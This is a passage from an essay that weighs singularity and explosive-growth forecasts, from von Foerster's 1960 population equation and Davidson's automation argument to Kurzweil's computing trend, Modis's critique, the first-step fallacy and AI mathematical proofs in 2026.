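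The rest of the loop depends on the fact that inventing something, such as the plough, takes the same effort whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million. If each person has an equal chance of inventing something, twice as many people will come up with twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population, and so does population itself. If the growth rate is *c* × *N*, the population satisfies d*N*/d*t* = *cN*². The solution, *N* = 1 / (*c*(*t*₀ − *t*)), is the 1960 curve with an exponent of exactly 1, and it becomes infinite at the date *t*₀.

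The historical figures fit surprisingly well. In 1700, when there were 610 million people, population grew by 0.33% a year. In 1900, with 1.6 billion, it grew by 0.83%, and in 1930, with 2 billion, by 1.08%. Each rate is slightly over half a percentage point per billion people, which is about what the constants in the 1960 paper imply. Events such as the Black Death interrupted the pattern, but it resumed afterward.

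Two quantities that both rise for thousands of years will look related even if neither affects the other. Kremer therefore also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of the Old World, the Americas and Australia before 1500. Those that began with more people had faster growth in both technology and population. There are only a handful of such cases, but they are better evidence for the mechanism than another well-fitting curve would be.

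Kremer's model can also produce an explosion when ideas get considerably harder to find, provided that extra output keeps turning into extra inventors. In one variant, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so a constant number of inventors would produce slower and slower percentage growth. With land's share at one-third, the growth rate of population is then proportional to *p*^(2/3). It rises more slowly with population than before, but still fast enough for the population to become infinite at a finite date.

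### The link that broke

Extra output stopped adding to the population. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not considered that couples might choose to have smaller families. Kremer, writing thirty years later, could take this into account. In a fuller version of his model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once people are rich enough, further increases in income lead them to have fewer children, and population growth falls.

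This happened first in the richest countries, during the nineteenth century. Worldwide, population growth did not peak until the 1960s, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). In many poorer countries, medicine and sanitation had cut death rates while birth rates were still high. This rapid growth probably explains why the actual population stayed above the forecast curve for so long, and it made the forecast look best just as the mechanism it relied on was failing.

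Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted the birth rate cut to about half its 1960 level, and they mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Shendruk puts today's global birth rate at roughly half the 1960 figure. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), the complexity researcher Luis Rocha argues that they never believed in the date and expected society to regulate its own numbers. The 1960 paper's subtitle does make its claim conditional with an "if". The paper was reasonable as a warning about what would follow from unchanged behaviour, and it failed only as a forecast of what people would do.

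Many people at the time thought famine would end population growth, and the 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine. Von Foerster and colleagues instead expected technology to keep feeding people for at least three more generations, and joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". They were right about the food, and world population has almost tripled since then, to about 8.3 billion according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Scott Alexander asks today's sceptics of AI where and why the curve will bend. A sceptic in 1960 who said that the population curve had to bend would have been right, but would quite likely have given the wrong reason if asked the same question.

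### Replacing people with AI workers

If the growth explosion failed because population stopped rising with output, it might resume once there are workers whose numbers do. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls the slowdown in population growth the cancellation of the singularity, and suggests that AI could bring the singularity back by allowing money to be used to create more researchers.

The most detailed version of this argument is *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for the charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson asks whether explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. At that rate the economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at the recent rate of about 3%.

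Davidson's historical argument has the same structure as Kremer's. For thousands of years, growth accelerated because ideas raised output, output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, falling birth rates broke this feedback loop in the leading economies, and since about 1900 their output per head has grown at a steady 2% a year. If AI systems could substitute very well for people, in research as well as in ordinary work, output could again be turned into more workers. A company that gets richer can buy more computers and run more copies of a program, whereas parents take about twenty years to raise a worker and have fewer children as they get richer.

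Davidson's second argument does not depend on ancient history. Economists who study the last century usually assume that machines have diminishing returns, because a fixed number of workers can operate only so many of them. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. Suppose a fully automated economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and each dollar of equipment produces 33 cents' worth of goods a year. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows by about 8% a year. For it to grow by 30% a year, each dollar of equipment would have to produce $1.20 worth of goods a year.

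That is far more than an ordinary factory achieves, so automation alone would not produce explosive growth. The machines would also have to be very productive for their price. A $50,000 computer that did the work of a $100,000-a-year employee would easily be productive enough, at least until competition from other such computers drove down the price of that work.

Another argument is that growth has increased greatly in the past and nobody is certain why, so 120 steady years are too few to rule out another increase. Davidson treats this as a reason to give explosive growth some probability. He concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while output per head has grown at a constant rate, which suggests that each improvement takes more effort than the last. The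 supply of new researchers will probably slow as population growth slows, so without AI the same theory points towards slower growth.

### The evidence of a steady century

The obvious objection is that output per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century. People adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet in that time, and none produced a lasting acceleration in growth. Someone who sees AI as another technology of this kind will expect it to help keep growth at about 2%.

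Davidson's theory also predicts the steady growth since 1900, because the loop had broken by then. Forecasters therefore cannot use that period to determine whether growth would stay steady if the loop were repaired. The period does show that impressive technology is not enough to accelerate growth. Electricity did an enormous amount of work, but it did not add to the number of researchers as AI might.

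Growth accelerates in estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and a curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to them goes to infinity by 2047. But estimates of ancient output depend heavily on estimates of ancient population, since incomes stayed near subsistence for most of history. The economic curve therefore partly repeats the population curve, with a date about twenty years later.

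Davidson also observes that growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the next had shortened in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and world growth would have reached 30% a year by the middle of the twentieth century. It did not, so the pattern has already failed once. For the near future, Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend, because its data are better and more recent. Over longer periods, he gives more weight to the accelerating trend.

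Experts have expected the steady trend to continue. In the survey Davidson considered the most comprehensive, they expected output per head to grow by an average of 2.1% a year to 2100, and all gave at least a 90% chance that the average would stay below 5%. But the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth figures and had not mentioned advanced AI or the longer-run acceleration of growth. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence of what economists expected if things went on as before, but tell us little about how AI would affect growth.

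The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before growth exploded. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, the owners of computers and software should receive a rising share of national income, eventually nearly all of it. The stock of capital should also grow faster than output, and productivity growth should accelerate. Nordhaus compared such predictions with economic data and concluded, in a 2021 paper, that a singularity was not near.

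Nordhaus's data come from before the current generation of AI, so his result is weak evidence about 2026. His method is still useful because it tests the mechanism directly. Someone who had tested the 1960 forecast that way, by checking whether the population was still growing faster as it got larger, would have seen it fail in the 1970s or 1980s. Economists can repeat Nordhaus's tests as AI spreads, and a forecaster who expects explosive growth should be willing to say roughly when the capital share will start to climb.

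Davidson also considered the objection that no part of the economy was growing explosively. That objection has become outdated since 2021. Williams describes AI as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in human history. But a new industry can grow very fast by drawing money, engineers and electricity from the rest of the economy, and the economy as a whole cannot grow that way.

### The slowest essential task

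The case for explosive growth is weakest if some essential work still needs people. In a simple hypothetical economy, labour is the only input and every product needs many different tasks in fixed proportions. If AI takes over the tasks that occupied 90% of the workers and does them for free, those workers all move to the remaining tasks, which then have ten times as many people. Output rises tenfold and then stops rising, however good the AI becomes at the tasks it already does.

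Whether tenfold growth counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Spread over 30 years, it comes to 8% a year. To average 30% a year, the economy would have to complete the transition in about nine years. If AI took over 99% of the work, output could rise a hundredfold, enough for about 18 years of growth at 30%. If AI took over all of it, this model would set no limit on output.

The last few per cent therefore matter more than all the rest. If a forecaster says that AI will do "nearly all" work, we can conclude very little about growth until we know what work remains. The model overstates this constraint because people can often find a substitute for whatever is scarce. If in-person medical care stayed expensive while everything else became cheap, for instance, people might use home monitoring and have fewer appointments. But the model also leaves out land, energy and raw materials,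 which can limit an economy even when no human workers are needed.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, lists four key open questions: how much physical bottlenecks will limit production, how strictly governments will regulate AI, how fast automation could proceed, and how much superhuman abilities are worth economically. Superhuman chess play adds almost nothing to output, but a machine that could only clean hotel rooms, and no better than a person, would add a great deal.

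### How fast institutions can change

People may keep doing a task for years after AI can do it well, because someone has to trust the AI, reorganise the work and change the rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people take it up, in contrast to something like a separate species. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that people who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a disappointment may have misunderstood it, since it does not depend on AI models being weak.

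In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

They place the debate on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the bottlenecks seriously, and they want more work that does both. Many heads of AI companies score high only on the first axis, assuming that a superintelligence would overcome any obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption. People who score high only on the second axis treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to make the technology fit them.

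Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. If discovery takes five years and trials take eight, an AI that discovered drugs instantly would reduce the total from 13 years to eight, and further improvements in discovery would not shorten it. Sceptics often end their argument here, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials themselves could be faster, for example by testing some effects in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change to allow this.

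This makes their position more persuasive, but also less useful for ruling out very fast change. If people can remove bottlenecks, they partly choose how fast institutions move, and past delays are an uncertain guide to future ones. A government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might approve in months what normally takes years, or it might ban the technology. Kapoor and colleagues themselves complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

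Forecasters of explosive growth can also reply that the feedback loop does not have to include the slowest institutions. Hospitals and courts could carry on much as before while AI systems designed chips, ran factories and built more computers, since the output of those industries alone could be used to produce more AI. Growth in the whole economy would look modest at first and rise as the automated part came to dominate. For this to work, the automated industries would need enough land, power and materials, and could not depend on anything the slower institutions control. They would probably still need building permits and electricity connections, however.

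Slow adoption offers the least protection in AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own laboratories as soon as it has one, without needing approval from a hospital or a court. Kapoor and colleagues therefore test self-improvement as a separate question. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, and the team plans to repeat the trials regularly with newer models.

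## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the singularity its best-known date, 2045, based largely on the falling price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil compared 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. For each, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

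The 49 machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, but he expected progress in computing to continue. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he recalls that transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes without losing the vacuum. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve, and that the pressure to find a successor grows as its limits become apparent. He thought the sixth technology would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

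Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains combined around 2049. The brain estimate is very rough, but if computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years.

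Kurzweil allowed some extra time for software and predicted human-level AI by 2029. He chose 2045 for the singularity because he expected the computing power built that year to be about a billion times that of all human brains combined. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he explains that he uses "singularity" in its event-horizon sense, so no quantity has to become infinite in that year.

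### From the first cells to the internet

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, also has a chart that plots milestones such as the first cells, the first humans, writing and the computer against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few years. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, and that the 21st century will therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Counting each decade at its final pace gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

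The forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled most of these milestones himself and did not think they could support such a conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he explains that he gathered 14 lists and tried, without much success, to keep them independent. One list came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data were weak from the start, such as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Of the lists that came with dates, only the astronomer Carl Sagan's ran from the big bang to the internet. Kurzweil added the average of 13 of the lists as if it were a new list, then cited all 15 as independent sources.

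Another reason to distrust such lists is that people know far more about recent history than about the distant past, so the events they consider important will cluster near the present whether or not progress is speeding up.

Modis prefers to fit an S-curve to the milestones. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, change was fastest around 1990 on his curve. Modis (2012) concludes that the baby boomers will have seen more change in their lives than anyone before or after them. But he describes the S-curve's fit as only "a little better" than the exponential's, and says the data are too uncertain to take either fit seriously.

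*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis) later compared both curves with events. It reports that the exponential predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The S-curve predicts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. The result depends heavily on what Modis counts as a milestone. He had counted the internet, but not the smartphone, which spread through most of the world in those years. If AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 are a milestone, they came eight years after the last date on the exponential and seven years before the date on the S-curve.

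Kurzweil also seems to have missed that the gaps in the milestone chart shrink towards a finite date. Modis's exponential dates are about 13, 7 and 3 years apart, each gap roughly half the one before. If the halving continued, the gaps would add up to about 27 years from 1995, so infinitely many milestones should have occurred by about 2022. The rate of milestones grows exponentially with each milestone but hyperbolically over time, like the population in the 1960 forecast. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* re-analyses the series as a hyperbola and finds it surprising that Kurzweil did not recognise it as one.

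### Finding the ceiling

Modis thinks all natural growth follows an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that computing has a ceiling but believes that, under the laws of physics, it is too high to matter this century. Early data cannot settle the question. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. With no ceiling, it is e^(0.5*t*) at time *t*. With a ceiling *K*, it is *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)e^(−0.5*t*)).

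| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| 14 | 1,097 | 988 | 523 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 957 |

By time 8 the quantity has doubled almost six times, yet the exponential and the lower S-curve are only about 5% apart. Someone with measurements accurate to 10% could not tell whether the ceiling was 1,000, 10,000 or absent. At time 14 the exponential is twice as high as the lower S-curve, but that S-curve has passed its halfway point. A good fit to early data is therefore no evidence against a ceiling or for a nearby one, so a forecaster has to learn about the ceiling from something other than the curve.

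Modis tries to estimate how much growth a trend has left from what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth starts to look explosive. He first shows that an exponential has no real knee, since it grows by the same percentage everywhere and the apparent bend moves when the vertical axis is redrawn. He still uses the apparent knee for his estimate. In three cases (world population, American oil production and the transistors on Intel's chips), he finds that growth began to look explosive at between 3% and 28% of the final ceiling. He concludes that a trend at its knee has less than a hundredfold increase left.

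If the knee depends on the observer, so does a ceiling calculated from it. For population, Modis gets 28% if the explosion began around 1950 and 8% if it began in the 17th century. His figure for transistors has also proved wrong. He expected their number to grow at most about thirtyfold from the level of 2006, when Intel's largest processor had about 1.7 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, so each piece has about sixty times as many as the Intel processor.

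Kurzweil's main defence is that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over, so computing as a whole keeps improving. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity extended*, accepts that S-curves can follow one another but says that slow periods separate them. Kurzweil's own charts of computer memory and communications show such pauses, so the two disagree mainly about how long the pauses last. A ten-year pause would make a forecast for 2029 wrong but would hardly affect the claim that a singularity will happen eventually.

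### A law or a trend

Kurzweil calls his pattern a law. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper had warned against confusing laws with trends. A law states what will happen whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend continues only as long as its conditions last. Popper's example was population growth, which he said might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate of world population peaked about ten years after the book was published.

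The science writer Adam Becker makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*. He objects that Kurzweil treats an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes another passage from the book, in which Becker calculates that if energy use kept growing at its present rate, in 3,700 years humanity would need all the energy from every star in the observable universe.

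The calculation implies that energy use grows by a little over 2% a year. It effectively answers Jeff Bezos, Becker's target in that passage, who fears that civilisation will stagnate if energy use stops growing. But it doesn't work well against Kurzweil, who needs his trend to last only until 2045, when energy use would be only about 50% higher than it is now.

When two more critics argued in 2011 that his law is not a real law, Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe a gas reliably although nobody can predict the path of any one molecule. He argued that individual inventions are likewise unpredictable but their combined effect is not. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules and say when the result will fail. Unlike the behaviour of a gas, technological progress also depends on human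 decisions, such as whether to spend another billion dollars on a chip factory.

He does offer a mechanism. In his 2001 model, computing power is proportional to *W*, the knowledge of how to build computers, and better computers help people add to that knowledge. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, and both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, growth becomes double exponential.

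The model meets Popper's demand for conditions, but the conditions are strict. Suppose that new discoveries get harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power. Then *W* grows only with the square of time, far slower than an exponential, even if spending stays constant and computers keep helping. Kurzweil fitted his curve to the prices of computers and did not separately measure how much computers help design their successors. Without that measurement, the trend cannot be used to rebut a specific reason to expect a slowdown. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes him for using it this way, assuming that accelerating technology will overcome any obstacle.

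### The complexity brake

The 2011 critics, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, were willing to suppose that the hardware would arrive but doubted that the software would. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that people could get software as capable as the brain by understanding the brain scientifically, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

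Allen and Greaves doubted the scientific route because of what they called the complexity brake. They argued that the more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their comparison between a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, and the brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job. Copying the brain would not solve the problem, because even a perfect scan does not show how the parts behave. They expected the brake to slow AI research as well. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011), they write that Kurzweil's timetable requires a "massive acceleration" in the understanding of "every facet of the human brain".

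In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written to address such objections. He also argued that the brain cannot be as intricate as Allen claimed, because the instructions for growing it must fit in the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He concluded that the brain must repeat relatively few designs. In a passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes, he added that much of AI had progressed without any insight into the brain.

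The genome's size limits the complexity of the instructions for building a brain more than the complexity of an adult brain, which has also learned from years of experience. The point about AI turned out to be more important. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, which still cannot explain how the brain produces thought, but AI did not have to wait for that explanation. Today's leading models come from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text.

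Their argument that the brake would hold back AI itself was weaker. AI Impacts points out that they gave no measure of how fast AI was improving or how far it had to go. Without both measures, they could not show that slow progress and a long way to go would delay the singularity beyond 2045. Something like a complexity brake could still exist in AI research if each improvement takes more researchers and more experiments than the last. People can measure whether this is happening.

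### What cheaper computing is worth

The economist John Quiggin accepted Kurzweil's computing trend and asked how it would affect the economy. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), he writes that people whose lives centred on computers felt they were living through unprecedented change, while technological progress elsewhere had become very slow. He adds that the average American spent more time in the car getting to work and the shops than a generation earlier, and that nothing from recent biotechnology had matched penicillin or the contraceptive pill. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* is otherwise fairly sympathetic, but suggests that Kurzweil may have picked the technologies that suited his law and left out the many that did not.

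Quiggin then considers the elasticity of demand for computing, roughly the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the quantity bought, and total spending stays the same. At 1.5, people buy about 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. At 0.5, they buy 41% more and spend 29% less. If the price halves every two years for twenty years, spending rises 32-fold at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls to one thirty-second at 0.5.

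With an elasticity well above 1, computing would therefore come to dominate the economy, which would then grow at something like the pace of Moore's law. With an elasticity well below 1, computing would become almost free and almost irrelevant to growth. Only a value very close to 1 produces the steady growth of recent decades, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. He suggests the value might stay there because, in weather forecasting and perhaps many other problems, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last, so an exponential fall in price brings only steady progress.

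In 2005 Quiggin judged that the elasticity was slightly above 1. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out very fast growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), whose subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. He published it again in November with a new introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), which applies the question to AI. The price of running AI models is falling fast and demand is growing fast, but he doubts demand is growing fast enough to pay for the data centres. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. He adds that nobody can tell for sure.

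The comparison with fusion is unfair to Kurzweil, because he has kept the same date for human-level AI since 1999, while the predicted dates for fusion have kept moving back. The question about elasticity is better, because its answer could count against either side. Forecasters of explosive growth should expect spending on AI to keep rising as the price falls, and sceptics should expect it to level off.

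Productivity growth provides another economic test of the law. If the pace of innovation doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claims, one might expect productivity growth to double too. TCS Daily (2005) took 3.5% a year as the American rate for the decade ending in 2005 and calculated that the rate should then be 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. Productivity would then be more than seven times as high after twenty years. Actual growth averaged roughly 1.5% a year, for a total gain of about a third. Kurzweil could answer that productivity statistics omit much of the value of free digital services, but the omitted value would have to make up nearly all of the predicted gain to close the gap.

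### The forecast in 2026

Kurzweil's computing trend has continued, but it has not accelerated as he expected. For 2025, the formula in his 2001 essay gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale that January for about $2,000 ($1,100 in 2001 dollars), performs about 10^14 ordinary calculations per second. Nvidia says it can also perform up to 3.4 × 10^15 much less precise calculations per second, which are good enough for running many neural networks. Even without the cost of the rest of the computer, the card falls short of the formula's figure by a factor of about 17 for the less precise calculations and about 500 for ordinary ones.

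Measured from Kurzweil's figure for 2000, the price of computing has halved every 1.2 to 1.6 years, depending on which calculations one counts. That is impressive for a forecast over a quarter of a century, but double exponential growth required the halving time to shrink to about eleven months by 2025, and it did not. The sixth technology has not taken over either, and nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Much of the improvement came from chips that do many simple calculations at once.

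Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has held up better than most rival predictions, including Chalmers's more cautious one. Whether it turns out to be right depends on which version one uses. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge exchanging typed messages could not tell the machine from a person. AI in 2026 is close to that or past it, depending on how strict the test is. Becker quotes him as saying that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, which is much harder and would include manual work. When Sam Altman announced in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that experts disagreed, on the grounds that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

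Kurzweil was nearly right about when computers would read, but mostly wrong about how AI would develop. In 2001 he thought the "most compelling" way to create the software for machine intelligence was to copy the design of the brain, eventually by sending billions of tiny robots through its blood vessels to map every connection. Nobody has done this, and AI progressed without it. The same essay spends far less time, only a paragraph, on an idea much closer to what happened: training large neural networks to read, and then having them read all the world's literature. Kurzweil expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s.

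The theory that held up is fairly modest: much cheaper computing would let researchers find some route to capable AI. It doesn't require a law that covers evolution or a chart of milestones going back to the first cells. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, that will be good evidence for this theory but much weaker evidence for a singularity in 2045, because the later date also depends on how much such an AI can speed up its own development, which we can't infer from the price of computing.

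## From chess programs to proved conjectures: whether separate successes add up

Forecasters cannot tell from the price of computing which tasks AI will master, so many extrapolate from what it has already done. Programs beat the world's best players at chess and then at Go, and in 2026 they began proving famous conjectures, so these forecasters expect AI to master the rest of intellectual work too. The standard objection to this reasoning comes from machine translation and predates all of those successes.

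In the 1950s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on translation by computer and came to believe that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". In a story about a child's toys, the translator has to know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a program all the knowledge of this kind that it would need. Programs of the time produced rough translations, and many people took these as a sign that good ones would follow. He called this the fallacy of the first step, arguing that the distance from no translation to a bad one is usually much shorter than the distance from a bad one to a good one.

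The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the first-step fallacy a general criticism of AI. In his sense, people commit it when they take early success at a simple version of a task as a step towards the full task. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey can get closer to the moon by climbing taller trees, but it cannot reach the moon that way.

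The classic case is Herbert Simon's failed twenty-year forecast of 1965, which Mitchell traces to a 1960 book. Simon had successes to extrapolate from, since he and his colleague Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic by searching through possible steps. But the number of sequences to search grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With ten options at each step, an early computer could search all 100,000 five-step sequences but not all 10^20 twenty-step ones, so success with short proofs was very little evidence about long ones.

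A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. Mitchell recalls a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy hoped the perceptron, a simple neural network, would lead to a computer able to walk, talk, see and write. Skeptics were right for about half a century. But the perceptron was an ancestor of the networks behind today's language models, which talk and write fluently and have no difficulty with the box-in-the-pen example. The perceptron was a real first step, but nobody could have told from it how many more steps were needed.

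### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell wanted to explain why AI kept going through cycles of confident forecasts and disappointment. She blamed four mistaken assumptions:

- Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. This is the assumption behind the first-step fallacy, and her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which admirers all described as steps towards something much larger.
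- Easy things are easy and hard things are hard. Machines found chess easier than walking down a crowded pavement, because people do the second without noticing how complicated it is.
- A program does what its name suggests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised colleagues who had called a routine "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. Mitchell applies this to tests of "reading comprehension", on which programs beat people partly by exploiting statistical shortcuts.
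- Intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell doubts that anyone can separate it from the body, the emotions and common sense.

The last of these has held up worst, at least for intellectual work, because systems without bodies now do a great deal of it. The second has held up well. If difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, a machine that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove may still fail at something most researchers do every week.

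The first fallacy is harder to apply than it looks, because a reader who knew about it in 2021 could not have used it to tell which of Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 was a real step. Few later systems built on Deep Blue or Watson, but GPT-3 was an early version of the technology that proves conjectures today.

The objection fitted Deep Blue very well. When it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it ran on chips IBM had designed for chess and judged positions by rules that engineers and grandmasters had tuned. Making it stronger at chess would not have made it better at draughts. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned much of its skill, but it too could play only one game. A year later DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. All three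 games also have exact rules and a clear winner. Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's counterexample of charades, which people find easy but which was far beyond any AI in 2021.

Critics have generalised hastily too. In the 1960s Dreyfus argued that good chess depends on kinds of human thinking that digital programs leave out. Mac Hack, an MIT program, beat him in 1967, and his MIT opponent Seymour Papert replied to him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). The early failures of chess programs were a poor guide to their future, as the early successes of translation programs had been to theirs.

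### The mathematics of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

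Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was fair as mathematics. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would leave the hypothesis open. Infinitely many exceptions can make up 0% of an infinite set, as the square numbers do among the whole numbers.

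In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one mathematician calling the implications "staggering" and reports that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent ones by AI. On 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's report, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis he had found with Claude.

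Treating the August result as two-thirds of a proof would have been an example of the first-step fallacy. But the result was also evidence about Claude's abilities, since Claude had just done new work on a subject that specialists had studied for over a century. A forecaster who concluded only that Claude could do such work, and expected more from the next attempt, would have been reasoning well. Bar-Hillel's argument is about the distance left to the goal, and it is much weaker against someone measuring how quickly the system improves.

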